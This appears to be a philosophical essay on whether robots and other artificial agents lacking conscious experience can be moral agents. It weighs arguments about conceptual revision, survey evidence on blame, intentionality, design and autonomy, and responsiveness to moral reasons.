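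Critics of revisionist accounts complain that they drop conditions for moral agency. Revisionists do this openly, but they still need to justify it. Semler asks them to explain why the concept needs revising and what supports their particular revision, and thinks that most have not done so. In her view, better technology is not enough of a reason, just as climbing taller trees is not progress towards reaching the moon. She takes this comparison from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of early AI research.

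Accommodating accounts are meant to keep the traditional criteria, so they are the natural target for the complaint that someone has quietly lowered a standard. Semler describes her account as mainly accommodating, with some revisionary aspects, but concedes that accounts like hers might seem revisionary to some because they give less weight to the felt side of mental states. An account that keeps understanding but ignores feeling changes the criterion if feeling was part of what people meant by understanding, but not if it only accompanied understanding. So we can't defend an account against the charge of dilution by classifying it as accommodating, because we can't classify it until we know what the traditional criteria required.

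### Whether a new definition changes the subject

Long before philosophers argued about robots, Rudolf Carnap thought that philosophy should often replace a vague everyday concept with a more exact and useful one. He called this explication. One of his examples was "fish", which covered most animals that live in water until zoologists replaced the everyday concept with a narrower one that excludes whales. Carnap required the new concept to resemble the old one, but the resemblance did not have to be close.

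P. F. Strawson objected, in a 1963 essay on Carnap, that replacing a concept cannot clear up a puzzle about it. He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, handy for many jobs, but that someone who needs very thin slices for a microscope should use a tool made for cutting them.

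Both were right, but about people asking different questions. If Marvin, whose house Tommy destroyed, asks whether he should resent Tommy, telling him that Tommy is interactive, autonomous and adaptable in Floridi and Sanders's sense gives him information but does not answer his question. The same kind of description would give a useful answer to an engineer who wanted to know which of her programs might change their behaviour after installation. Strawson's objection therefore applies when someone offers the new concept as an answer to the old question.

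Manuel Vargas has given the fullest defence of revising a moral concept without abandoning it, notably in *Building Better Beings* (2013). He thinks that people ordinarily believe they have a kind of free will that they probably lack, and he would give up that belief but keep moral responsibility. Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, quotes him as saying that a philosopher may have to "jettison some aspects of our commonsense thinking". Vargas denies that this changes the subject, because the concept of responsibility is meant to govern how we praise and blame one another, and a revised theory can still do that. Similarly, chemists who discovered that water was not an element were still talking about water. On Vargas's theory, praise and blame are justified because over time they make us better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them.

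Someone who rejects the consciousness requirement could likewise argue that we can give up the common belief that moral agents must have experiences, as we gave up the belief that water is an element. But Vargas proposes his revision because he thinks we might have to conclude that nobody is responsible for anything if we kept the belief he rejects. Human beings have experiences, so keeping the consciousness requirement would not threaten our status as moral agents. Someone who wants to drop that requirement needs another reason, such as a convincing case of a moral agent without experiences.

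### A test by consequences

Vargas's appeal to the job of a concept suggests a test for dilution. When we learn that something is a moral agent, we ordinarily conclude that it has obligations, can do wrong, and can deserve blame for doing wrong without an excuse. If something can meet an account's conditions without these conclusions following, the account has diluted the concept.

The test works only if "obligation", "wrong" and "blame" keep their usual meanings. Otherwise a revisionist can pass it by redefining these words too, as Floridi and Sanders do with "accountable". So it helps to ask what people could reasonably say and do. If a mail filter deletes a letter from a hospital, the patient can't sensibly tell the filter that it ought to have known better or reject its excuse, though he can complain to the company that sold it. Since none of the usual conclusions holds for the filter,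 the account that makes it a moral agent fails the test.

Suppose a robot nurse of the kind Semler has in mind promised a patient that it would ring her daughter, but didn't because it ranked finishing its round early above keeping the promise. Suppose too that it took the promise to be a reason to ring and could have acted on that reason. The patient can tell the robot that it should have rung, ask why it didn't, and refuse to accept the answer. None of these responses seems out of place just because the robot feels nothing. If Semler is right that such a robot could respond to moral reasons, the conclusions about obligation and wrongdoing seem to follow.

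The conclusion about blame is less secure. The patient can judge that the robot was at fault, but the robot will not feel guilty, and no penalty will hurt it. Semler grants that some praise would be pointless, such as praise meant to make the recipient happy. She also says that people whose views focus on retribution or relationships should make clear that they are discussing some other part of morality, not moral agency as such. A critic should press her on this point, because many people think that someone who deserves blame deserves to suffer for what he did, at least by feeling guilty. If deserving to suffer is part of blame, then an account that sets it aside has changed the purpose of "moral agent", even if the robot meets all her conditions. If blame is mainly a judgment about how someone responded to reasons, her account passes. The test does not settle which view of blame is correct,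 but it shows that the two sides would have to resolve that question.

The test for dilution should cover only the conclusions that gave us a reason to have the concept of a moral agent. Until now we could also conclude that a moral agent had a mother, but meeting one that didn't would not dilute the concept. Some critics will want the test to include the conclusion that a moral agent can itself be wronged. That may be a good reason to care about moral agents, but these critics have to argue for including it, especially if only beings with experiences can be wronged.

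### When the charge begs the question

A critic may argue that a genuine moral agent must genuinely understand what it does, that genuine understanding is felt, and that the robot therefore isn't a genuine moral agent. This argument begs the question, because nobody who doubted the conclusion would accept that genuine understanding is felt. The word "genuine" makes this hard to notice, because everyone agrees that a moral agent must be genuine in some sense.

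The critic can do better by saying what the robot couldn't do, or what we would be wrong to do to it, because it feels nothing. For instance, the critic might argue that an agent that has never suffered will misjudge how much suffering matters, or that it is unfair or pointless to blame something that can't feel guilt. Those claims may be false, but we can assess them without first deciding whether the robot is a moral agent.

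Defenders of the robot can beg the question too. Semler's thesis requires that any criterion for moral agency be empirical and observable. She would accept consciousness as a criterion only if we could test for it, because a criterion that nobody can apply won't help us classify a new kind of entity. But this practical reason is no evidence that the criterion is false, and she acknowledges this as a limitation of her method. Her argument therefore doesn't refute a critic who thinks that experience is both necessary and undetectable.

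Building experience into the concept of a moral agent would be legitimate in one case, where experience is part of what the term means. We don't beg the question when we refuse to call a married man a bachelor, because "bachelor" means an unmarried man. If "moral agent" included experience in the same way, a moral agent without experience would be a contradiction, and the critic would not need a further explanation. How people use the relevant words is some evidence of whether it does.

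### Ordinary judgments about responsibility and experience

Shepherd asked 179 adults, recruited online, to imagine machines that look, talk and act just like humans. Some read that the machines feel pain, experience emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate. Others read that they do none of these things. One of the machines, Sal, notices that a man has left his wallet on a table in a coffee shop, and either returns it or steals it. Participants then rated several statements on a six-point scale. (The article labels the ends the wrong way round, but Shepherd treats high numbers as agreement.) For the statement that Sal acted of his own free will, the average was 4.98 if he was conscious and 2.97 if he wasn't, whether he returned the wallet or stole it. Shepherd gives no separate averages for moral responsibility and blame, but reports that those ratings followed the same pattern.

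That is a large difference, but the participants don't seem to have been responding to a contradiction. The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, and people asked whether a married man was a bachelor would presumably answer close to 1, not close to 3. Of the 94 participants who answered about the nonconscious Sal, 68 agreed to some degree that it made sense to suppose he lacked consciousness and behaved just like a human being.

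Shepherd's description of the nonconscious machines also removed more than experience. A reader who learns that Sal does not "consciously deliberate" may conclude that he doesn't deliberate at all, and then hardly anyone would hold him responsible. The word "conscious" encourages this reading, since the online dictionary senses listed in Sytsma and Snater's *Supplemental Materials for “Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will”* include being aware of what one is doing and being deliberate or intentional. Philosophers have learned to separate these senses from felt experience, but survey participants may not have.

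Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, adapted Shepherd's scenario and left deliberation out of the description. They told some of their 278 student participants that humanoid robots really felt pain, saw colours and had emotions. They told others that the robots only appeared to have these experiences, but processed information in a way that let them do everything humans do. Both groups rated the robots about equally able to reason and reflect. Participants rated the robots described as conscious higher for free will, but the difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05). Ratings did not differ significantly on five questions about moral responsibility, which covered blame, punishment and reward.

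This result fits the suspicion that Shepherd's participants were reacting partly to a lack of deliberation. It is far from conclusive, because the study may have missed a real difference, and some students may not have believed that robots could feel anything, whatever they read in the story. Nahmias and colleagues think that experience is essential to free will, because nothing can matter to an agent that feels nothing. In support, they report that the effect on judgments about free will seemed to be mediated by the emotions that participants attributed to the robots, including guilt and shame. But their finding on responsibility does not support the claim that people treat experience as part of what responsibility means.

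In an earlier study with 324 students, the same researchers compared robots with humans who behaved identically. One character, for example, yells when a car door slams on a hand, and another apologises for spilling water on someone. Students rated the robots as less free and less responsible than the humans. Those who thought the robots were conscious rated them as more responsible than other students did. But the researchers had not assigned anyone to that belief, so some students may just have been more generous to robots in every respect. It made no detectable difference whether the robots learned from experience or came with all their knowledge programmed, although learning is one of the features Floridi and Sanders use to separate agents from mere things.

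In some cases people judge a machine much as they judge a human. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, analysed answers from 513 people about a potato grower called Jarvis, who uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. The pollution either made people ill or did no harm because heavy rain diluted it. The type of agent made no significant difference to how wrong people thought the action was, although Stuart and Kneer had expected participants to judge the human most harshly and the robot least. The ratings depended instead on whether Jarvis knew, which accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation, setting the other factors aside. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment on how mock jurors assign fault for harm involving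 generative AI, reports in its review of earlier research that blame was also relatively similar for the human, the company and the robot. But the story about Jarvis did not mention conscious experience, so we don't know whether participants imagined that the robot had any.

Other experiments did find differences in blame, but the two driving studies cited in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* had opposite results. In one, when a human and a machine shared the driving and both made a mistake, people blamed the machine less than the human. In the other, people blamed automated drivers more than human drivers in every situation tested.

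Ratings may reflect people's motives as well as their concepts. In another of Shepherd's experiments, participants were given a story about Jim, whose left hand, over which he has no conscious control, punches another man. When the story described Jim as violent and proud of it, participants tended to agree that he deserved blame (4.23 out of 6), although they tended to deny that he had acted of his own free will (2.91). When it described him as a pacifist, the blame rating fell to 3.20. Shepherd suspects that people wanted to blame the violent Jim and adjusted their other answers to fit.

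Evidence about usage can show whether an account departs from common sense, and so whether its author owes an explanation. Shepherd concludes that philosophers should either explain how consciousness is connected to free will and responsibility or justify giving up the connection. His conclusion returns to Semler some of the burden Semler tried to shift, but less than Shepherd's figures suggest if the later study is right about responsibility.

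How people use a concept does not show whether common sense is correct. Stuart and Kneer make this point about a study in which people attributed mental attitudes to machines as readily as to humans, which does not show that the machines had any. They add that if enough people blame machines, the practice will in time acquire moral and legal significance. It may well acquire legal significance, but that would not make the machines guilty, just as medieval courts did not make pigs guilty by trying and executing them.

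### Whether there is one concept to dilute

People who make the charge of dilution assume that there was a reasonably definite concept to dilute. Behdadi and Munthe doubt this, at least for the debate about machines. Some participants hold that nothing can be a moral agent unless it can be responsible, while others think that a machine could do wrong without being responsible for it. A few hold that a machine could be responsible without being a moral agent. Many introduce their own terms, such as "quasi-responsibility" or "surrogate agency". Behdadi and Munthe conclude that many of these proposals conflict much less than their proponents suppose. If so, people who accuse one another of dilution may each have a different original concept in mind.

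They propose asking how far machines ought to take part in practices whose participants we normally treat as moral agents, instead of asking what the conditions for moral agency are and whether machines meet them. They think we could discuss machines' participation without ever using the term "moral agent", and nobody could then dilute it.

They also give a good reason to distrust arguments from definition. Suppose we define artificial moral agents as things that do wrong but are never to blame. Some moral theories hold that whoever does wrong without an excuse deserves blame, and our definition would rule those theories out without arguing against them. A critic who defines moral agents as conscious and then concludes that robots can't do wrong likewise rules out the opposing view without arguing against it.

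But we sometimes have to answer the old question to answer the normative one. Whether a hospital should let a robot hand out medicines may depend mainly on how often the robot makes mistakes, and Behdadi and Munthe are right that calling it a moral agent adds nothing there. But if the hospital wants to treat the robot as the party at fault when a patient dies, we need to know whether the robot could have recognised the danger as a reason to stop before we can decide whether that is fair to the patient's family. Behdadi and Munthe face a similar problem when they consider holding machines responsible whenever doing so is socially useful, and ask whether we would then have to do the same to infants. They also expect that there may be no rule that excludes all machines without also excluding some humans who should be included.

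Semler replies that disagreement about the conditions for moral agency is a reason to work on them rather than give up. She also doubts that our dealings with a thing can settle its moral standing. Someone who grows fond of a voice on the telephone will change her mind about it when she learns that it is automated. She does so because she was wrong about what she was talking to, not because her dealings with it changed.

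## Being the source of an action

Wind can flatten Marvin's house, but it can't be a source of moral action, because it doesn't act. On the standard theory, Tommy the man acts when he swings the sledgehammer, because his beliefs, desires and intentions cause the swing in the right way. We can also use them to identify his reason for swinging it.

The words "in the right way" rule out some accidents. Suppose that Tommy, on his way to the house, gets so excited about destroying it that his hands shake, he drops his cigarette and the house burns down. His belief and desire have caused exactly what he wanted, but he didn't burn the house down intentionally. Philosophers disagree about what the right way is, and Semler does not try to settle it. The accident lacks guidance, because Tommy's plan did not control what his hands did. Feeling in control would not have supplied that guidance. A defender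 of the consciousness requirement might propose that a movement is an action only if the agent feels in control of it, but Tommy could have wrongly felt in control of his shaking hands and still not have burned the house down on purpose.

### Whether beliefs, desires and intentions must be felt

Semler argues that beliefs, desires and intentions don't have to involve experience, though she doesn't claim that they never do. Her argument requires only that a person can have some of each without feeling anything.

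Semler gives the example of Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country. Kaitlyn relies on this belief when she takes her passport to Zurich, but there is nothing it is like to hold it, and she may not think about it for months. Semler adds that experience is not part of the main theories of belief. Some philosophers identify a belief with an internal representation. Others say that people have a belief if they show the right patterns of behaviour, or if they are in a state with the right causal relations to perception, behaviour and other mental states.

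Desires are harder, because wanting something often feels like something. Semler's example is Thea, who wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. She wants to write on the board because she wants to share what she knows, and Semler thinks this further desire is too abstract to have a feel. Thea may feel fulfilled in the end, but she does not feel fulfilled while she is looking for a marker. Semler relies on the Humean account of desire, which defines a desire by how it combines with beliefs to produce action. She rejects theories that define desire by pleasure, arguing that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure must be distinct from the desire.

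Semler imagines that Ambre intends to raise her arm and does so. The arm may feel heavy, but the intention has no feel of its own. If intending something is having a plan, as Michael Bratman holds, then it is mostly a matter of fitting means to ends. Semler concludes that an entity with no experience could have all three states, and so could act intentionally.

Semler's argument against pleasure-based theories is too quick. Sugar's dissolving is distinct from its solubility, but nothing that can't dissolve is soluble. A desire might likewise be a disposition to enjoy getting something, and then only beings capable of enjoyment could have desires. So she needs the Humean account to be right, and it faces a difficulty that Mogensen (2025) discusses at length in *Once More, Without Feeling*. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he finds switched off. He doesn't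 enjoy doing this and sees nothing good in it. His disposition causes his behaviour, as a desire would, but it doesn't make the behaviour sensible.

Quinn thinks the man lacks the thought that turning on radios would lead to something good. Declan Smithies thinks he lacks any feeling of wanting them on. Mogensen argues that either the thought or the feeling could make sense of what he does. If so, an agent that never felt drawn to anything could still act intelligibly, provided it judged some things to be worth doing. Thea, for instance, may simply think it good that her students learn.

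Mogensen imagines an agent called Artemis, who reflects on what to do and acts on her judgments but has no emotions, pleasures or pains. Since she may still see colours and hear sounds, the example shows at most that an agent can lack feelings that are good or bad, not that it can lack all experience.

Kaitlyn, Thea and Ambre also have experiences, which leaves a gap in Semler's argument. A person's unfelt beliefs might count as beliefs only because she can also have experiences, and Semler's examples can't rule this out. To close the gap, she has to rely on theories of belief that leave experience out, and some philosophers reject those theories.

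### Whether a state can be about something without experience

Kaitlyn's belief is about Switzerland. Philosophers call this feature intentionality, which is different from intending to do something. According to the phenomenal intentionality hypothesis, all intentionality comes, directly or indirectly, from conscious experience. Mogensen explains that supporters of the hypothesis usually require an unconscious belief to be at least potentially conscious, or to be suitably related to the same subject's conscious states. Kaitlyn's belief qualifies because she can bring it to mind. If the hypothesis is true, a robot with no conscious experience would have no beliefs, however well its internal states guided it to Zurich. On the standard theory, it would therefore perform no intentional actions either.

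This challenge to Semler is more serious than the objections she considers, because someone who holds the hypothesis can accept everything she says about Kaitlyn and still deny that the robot believes anything. The challenge also does not beg the question, since philosophers defend the hypothesis on grounds unrelated to moral agency.

However, Mogensen points out that cognitive scientists often appeal to representations that have no connection with consciousness, which is a problem for the hypothesis. To explain how we see depth, for instance, they say that the visual system compares the images from the two eyes, though nobody can become aware of making the comparison. Supporters can reply that the comparison contributes to a visual experience and so is indirectly connected to consciousness. This reply still excludes the robot, but supporters then have to explain why contributing to an experience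 can make a state about something if guiding a body safely round obstacles cannot.

### Free choice and the intention to act

Kenneth Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* starts from a broad notion of agency, on which dogs perform acts but a tree growing leaves does not. People, unlike dogs, can also deliberate about reasons. A moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong. Himma grants that neither condition mentions consciousness, but thinks it reasonable to hold that both presuppose it.

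His example of unfree behaviour is a person injected with a drug that makes him helplessly angry. This person is conscious and feels the anger intensely, but he lacks control. The example therefore shows that experience is not enough for free choice, but it doesn't show that free choice requires experience.

Deliberation looks more promising for Himma. A woman who is deciding whether to report a colleague turns the considerations over in her mind, and it is hard to imagine her doing this without feeling anything. But deliberating also makes the considerations available to her together, so that she can compare them and use them to decide what to do. This availability is access consciousness, which a zombie would also have. Himma needs to show that the woman's deliberation would fail if the considerations were available to her in this way but she felt nothing.

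Himma also argues that only conscious beings can be accountable, since praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states like pride and shame. This may be a good reason not to blame a robot, but not to deny that it acted, since on his own view dogs act without being accountable.

Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), thinks that machines fail at an earlier point. She lists five conditions for the kind of action that we can morally evaluate:

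1. The agent has internal mental states, including beliefs, desires and an "intending to act".
2. The agent's body does something.
3. The internal states cause what the body does.
4. This has an effect on the outside world.
5. The effect falls on someone who can be helped or harmed.

A computer that switches off a life-support machine plausibly meets the last four conditions. Johnson argues that computers cannot meet the first because they have no mental states. Even if we called some of their states mental, Johnson argues, they would still not intend to act.

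Johnson explains this requirement with two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Each believes Mary is about to do something reprehensible, wants to stop her and sees a gun within reach, but only John shoots. The difference is that John formed an intending to act, and Johnson attributes this to his freedom, which she admits is somewhat mysterious. She considers the reply that some computers are not deterministic either, and answers that we can't know whether they are free in the way that humans are.

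If we can't know this, we aren't entitled to conclude, as she does, that computers can never be moral agents. Her account of John is also doubtful. If nothing about him explains why he shot and Jack didn't, it is hard to see why the shooting was up to him rather than a matter of chance. Compatibilists, who think we can be free even if everything we do has sufficient prior causes, would look for a difference in how the two men weighed their reasons. Two machines could also differ in that way.

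Semler includes Johnson among the philosophers who seem to assume, without saying so, that moral agents must be conscious. But the story of John and Jack does not depend on what either man experiences. Both are conscious, and Johnson does not say that they felt anything different. If her argument succeeds, it excludes machines because they are not free, whether or not they feel anything.

### Whether autonomy brings experience with it

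Defenders of the consciousness requirement could also accept demanding conditions like Semler's and argue that anything that met them would have experiences. Mogensen explores several such arguments about autonomy, by which he means the capacity to govern oneself through rational reflection. Artemis is autonomous because she makes reasonably accurate judgments about what is worth doing, acts on them, knows enough about her situation and did not get her values through manipulation.

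Two of the arguments rely on scientific theories of consciousness. According to global workspace theories, the mind consists of many specialised systems working in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small central store that makes it available to all of them. An autonomous agent may need such a store, because without one its systems could not coordinate their work in light of everything it has reason to do. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the same mind represents it in the right way. An agent who asks whether she should act on a desire must represent that desire, so she may meet this condition.

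Mogensen takes both arguments seriously but finds gaps in them. An agent might have a single, coherent view of its situation without a mind made up of specialised systems. And reflecting on a desire might require only a thought about it, whereas the representation that makes a state conscious might be more like an inner perception.

If one of these arguments succeeds, then Semler's thought experiment, in which engineers build every relevant capacity into a robot but cannot make it conscious, describes something impossible, and the consciousness requirement is true. But this would give us a reason to think that a robot with those capacities was conscious, not a reason to deny that it was a moral agent.

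Mogensen prefers an argument about rational belief. When he looks out and sees his garden covered in snow, what the experience is like seems to be part of what justifies his belief that it has snowed. He compares this with blindsight. People with blindsight have no visual experience in part of their field of view, but when asked whether something is there, they can guess reliably. He thinks they have no justification for believing that something is there. If all our basic beliefs depend on experience in a similar way, a being without experience could not be rational enough to be autonomous.

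But besides lacking experience, people with blindsight have to be prompted to guess, so the information is not freely available to them. A hypothetical patient could have the answers occur to her unprompted and find, over years of checking, that they are almost never wrong. She would seem justified in stepping round a chair that she has no experience of seeing. Mogensen could reply that she checked by looking and touching, so her justification still goes back to experience. That is a fair reply, but someone who thinks a reliable process is enough to justify a belief will not accept that justification has to go back to experience.

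Mogensen suggests that such people may be talking about whether a belief is justified, whereas autonomy depends on whether the person is justified in holding it. He presents his conclusions about autonomy and consciousness as tentative. Even if he is right about rational belief, his argument concerns self-government and not action in general, since a man with wildly irrational beliefs about his neighbour can still knock down the neighbour's house on purpose.

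### Conscious agents and their unfelt actions

A critic might require that an agent have experiences, but not that it experience each of its acts. To answer Semler, that critic must still explain what a driver's other experiences contribute when she brakes without noticing.

The critic could say that the driver's habit counts because she was paying attention when she learned to drive. But a machine could acquire the same responses through practice, and the critic would have to explain why practice counts only if it is felt. Or the critic could say that the driver would notice if a child ran into the road, and would override her habit. This is an important difference between her and a simple cruise control. But noticing helps because it lets her use the information to plan what to do, and a robot could use it that way too.

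The phenomenal intentionality hypothesis provides a better answer. If it is true, the driver's beliefs are about traffic lights only because they are connected to her experiences, so without any experience she would have no beliefs to act on. Experience would then contribute to all her actions, including those she doesn't notice. Someone who accepts the hypothesis therefore has a good defence for requiring that an agent have experiences, but not that she be conscious of each act. A critic who rejects it needs another account of why the driver's braking is an action and the robot's is not.

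Mogensen describes a similar problem about moral standing. Some philosophers might say that we should respect an agent's autonomy only if the agent is conscious, even though unconscious agents could be just as autonomous. He worries that this resembles a prejudice, because it counts the same interference as wrong only when the agent is conscious. The charge of prejudice is less damaging to the critic here, who may deny that the driver and the robot are doing the same thing. But the critic must support that denial with more than the claim that the robot feels nothing.

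### Whether a designed agent can be the author of its actions

Even if a robot can act intentionally, someone else may have decided what it would want. Behdadi and Munthe call this worry the independence argument. If it is sound, a robot could perform actions without being a genuine source of them.

Johnson says that designer, user and device act together, and that the device is never an agent alone. Her example is a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Nobody involved meant to kill that child, but the mine exploded because a designer made it sensitive to pressure and soldiers buried it there. She thinks the same is true of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns which techniques work best. Its designer may no longer know how it does this, but the program still learns in the way it was programmed to learn.

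Johnson is right that the designers and users remain responsible, and that not knowing what their program will do makes them reckless rather than innocent. But this doesn't show that nothing they make could be an agent. A hired killer is still a source of the murder, even though he acts together with the people who trained and paid him. The landmine is not a source of the deaths it causes, but we can explain that by its inability to choose, without mentioning who made it.

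Hakli and Mäkelä offer a stronger version in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). They argue that a robot could have every capacity that moral agency requires and still not be responsible, because its history would deprive it of autonomy. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), they had already traced the problem to robots' history as products of engineering. They rely on Alfred Mele's theory that autonomy depends partly on how an agent came to have its values.

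We can see the appeal of such a theory if we change Tommy's story. One night, without Tommy's knowledge, a neuroscientist replaces his mild dislike of Marvin with a hatred that he can't give up. The next day Tommy thinks it over, endorses his hatred and knocks down the house. He acts on his own beliefs and desires, and he may be just like another man who came to hate Marvin over many years. Yet most people would hesitate to blame him as they would the other man.

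The doctoral thesis *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) explains how philosophers disagree about such cases. On nonhistorical accounts, an agent is autonomous if its present states fit together properly, for example if it acts on desires it endorses, or if it responds to reasons. Tommy may pass both tests. On historical accounts, he must also have the right kind of past, or at least not the wrong kind.

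Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that every designed machine is in Tommy's position. He distinguishes restricting what someone can choose from controlling how they choose. If X leaves Y only options that hurt Z, Y may still be responsible, since Y might want to hurt Z anyway. If X instead alters Y's mind so that Y can't conceive of doing anything else, Y is not responsible. Courtenage thinks designers control how machines choose, because they have to make sure a machine will pursue the goal they built it for.

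He argues that adding randomness would not help, since the designers would also have chosen to make the machine follow the random result. Letting the machine rewrite its own code would not help either, because it would decide what to change by standards that came from its original design. He makes an exception for companies and other organisations because their members have wills of their own.

But what Courtenage says about rewriting code also applies to people. A woman who gives up her parents' religion judges it by standards she learned from parents, teachers and friends, and she can't step outside all these influences at once. Courtenage partly recognises this. He cites Michael Garnett's argument that other people's influence on us can be weak enough to leave us free, and he allows that a designer's influence on a machine might be weak enough too. His example is a robot whose makers tell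 it to make people happy and leave it to learn how. He does not say where the threshold lies, but once he accepts that there is one, having a designer does not by itself disqualify an agent, and what matters is how much control the designer has.

Gudmunsen reaches a similar conclusion by examining what design is. On this account, to design something is to intentionally make or modify a physical thing so that it has a function, and the function must explain much of what the thing does. Evolution does not design us in this sense, because it has no intentions. A scientist who edited one gene in an embryo to protect the future child from cancer would not have designed the child either, since cancer resistance explains very little of what a person does. Dogs, after centuries of selective breeding, are a borderline case. Gudmunsen argues that designed systems generally lack the autonomy that responsibility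 requires, but rejects the claim that design always removes it.

The comparison with Tommy has another weakness. The neuroscientist overrode values Tommy already had and bypassed his ability to control his own mind. A robot had no values before its makers gave it some, and no existing control over its mind for them to bypass. In this respect it is more like an infant, whose parents start to shape her character before she can object. Upbringing usually leaves more room than engineering, because parents control less, other people also influence the child, and she can answer back. But even without a designer, upbringing can leave too little room, as it may have done for JoJo, the dictator's son.

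An agent's ability to examine and revise the values it has received therefore seems to matter more than whether someone intended it to have them. A robot nurse that was taught to value efficiency, but could come to see that efficiency matters less than a frightened patient, would be in a better position than JoJo. If its makers had ensured that it could never reconsider, it would be in much the same position as Tommy. Historical theorists may still think that deliberate engineering matters in itself, but they then need to explain why a child can take credit for her kindness when her parents deliberately raised her to be kind.

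This objection does not depend on whether the agent has experiences. The manipulated Tommy is fully conscious, and giving a robot the ability to feel pain would not make its values any more its own. If creatures without experience evolved on another planet, the objection would not apply to them, because nobody would have designed them. Courtenage and Gudmunsen both reject the consciousness requirement and still doubt that ordinary designed machines can be responsible, so these doubts do not support the requirement.

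### Representing oneself as the one who acts

An agent may also need to know that an action is its own. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that some shopper was spilling sugar, but he fixed the sack only when he thought "I am spilling it". Philosophers call this kind of representation first-personal, or de se.

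In a 2021 article, Miguel Ángel Sebastián argues that moral agency requires first-person representations because an agent can't be aware of its own actions without them. Semler reports that Sebastián leaves open whether such representations require phenomenal consciousness, but thinks the answer will determine whether AI systems can be moral agents. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that action requires first-person representations. An animal that sees food and reaches for it doesn't obviously need a thought about itself, since its perception can guide only its own limbs.

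Even if Cappelen and Dever are right about action in general, they may be wrong about responsible action. A robot nurse that has promised to ring a patient's daughter might record that unit 12 made the promise. If it doesn't recognise that it is unit 12, it won't see the promise as a reason for it to ring. To be responsible for keeping its promises, it must be able to connect that record to itself.

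It is less clear that the connection has to be felt. When Perry realised that he was the one spilling sugar, his behaviour changed because he applied the information to himself. A robot could do this if a record about unit 12 affected its plans the way information about its own battery does. Someone who thinks that this is not a real first-person thought could argue that to think of oneself as "I" is to think of oneself as the subject of one's experiences. But a person can recognise that she made a promise without thinking about her experiences, so that claim also needs an argument.

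## Acting for a moral reason

An agent can act intentionally, know that the action is its own and still do the right thing for a reason that has nothing to do with morality. Suppose a girl who can't swim falls off a harbour wall. She will drown without help, which is a moral reason to pull her out. Any of four rescuers might do it.

One rescuer is a robot that runs on a lookup table, which pairs each set of sensor readings with a movement. Its readings match the entry for a small body splashing in deep water, so it lowers a hook. Another is an attendant who pulls the girl out because the rule book requires attendants to pull out anyone who falls in, though he has never wondered what the rule is for. A third recognises her as the daughter of a rich hotel owner and hopes for a reward. The last is a woman who sees that the girl will drown and jumps in to save her.

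All four do what the moral reason supports, but only the woman clearly does it for that reason. We can see this by changing the story. If the rule covered only people with mooring permits, the attendant would leave the girl in the water. If the girl were a deckhand's daughter, the man who wants a reward would walk on. If the table had no entry for small bodies, the robot wouldn't move. The woman would jump in all three cases, though she would stay on the wall if she saw that the girl was a strong swimmer playing a game.

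Making the other rescuers more reliable would not remove the difference. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, discusses Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. She argues that even if an invisible hand ensured that the pursuit of profit always led to fair prices, the grocer would still act well only by accident, just as someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal reads a great novel only by accident. Engineers could extend the robot's table to cover every accident that ever happens in the harbour, and the robot would then save everyone, but never because they needed saving. Arpaly concludes that people deserve moral praise for a right action only if they do it for the reasons that make it right.

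Wanting to do the right thing is not enough either. Arpaly imagines Ron, a Jewish extremist who would like to kill Tamara but refrains because she is also Jewish. He believes it is wrong to kill a fellow Jew but not wrong to kill in general. Ron wants to do what is right and does it, but Tamara's ethnicity is not what makes killing her wrong. The attendant may be in a similar position. The girl's need plays no part in his decision if he thinks his whole duty is to obey the rule book, but it does play a part, through the rule, if he obeys because he trusts the people who wrote it to know how to keep people alive.

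### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed an influential account of reasons-responsiveness in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They think a responsible agent needs "guidance control" over what it does. An agent has this control when a moderately reasons-responsive mechanism causes the action (Caruso 2015, *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*). A mechanism here is the way an action comes about, such as deliberation or habit.

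Responsiveness consists of receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on them. Fischer and Ravizza demand more receptivity than reactivity. The mechanism must recognise reasons, including moral ones, in a pattern that we can understand, but it need only be capable of leading the agent to act differently because of some such reason. Someone who would interrupt his lunch to save one drowning child or three, but not two, would fail the test of receptivity, because we couldn't make sense of what he took to be a reason. The man who walks past the deckhand's daughter may pass both tests. He knows that her drowning is a reason to help, and there may be some situation in which he would act on such a reason. If there is, he is to blame for not helping her.

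Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three capacities. Her example is Aleks, who is choosing between a short path home that would injure a bystander and a longer one that would injure nobody.

Aleks needs to be sensitive to the morally relevant features of his situation, so he must pick out the injury as morally important. He must also recognise it as a reason, by counting it against the short path. A person can do one of these things without the other. Someone may know that causing pain counts against an action but be so bad at reading faces that he doesn't notice when people are in pain. Finally, Aleks needs what Semler calls regulative control, the ability to weigh reasons against each other and change his conduct accordingly. If the bystander moved out of the way, he could take the short path after all. (Fischer and Ravizza use "regulative control" for actual access to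 alternative possibilities, which they think responsibility does not require.)

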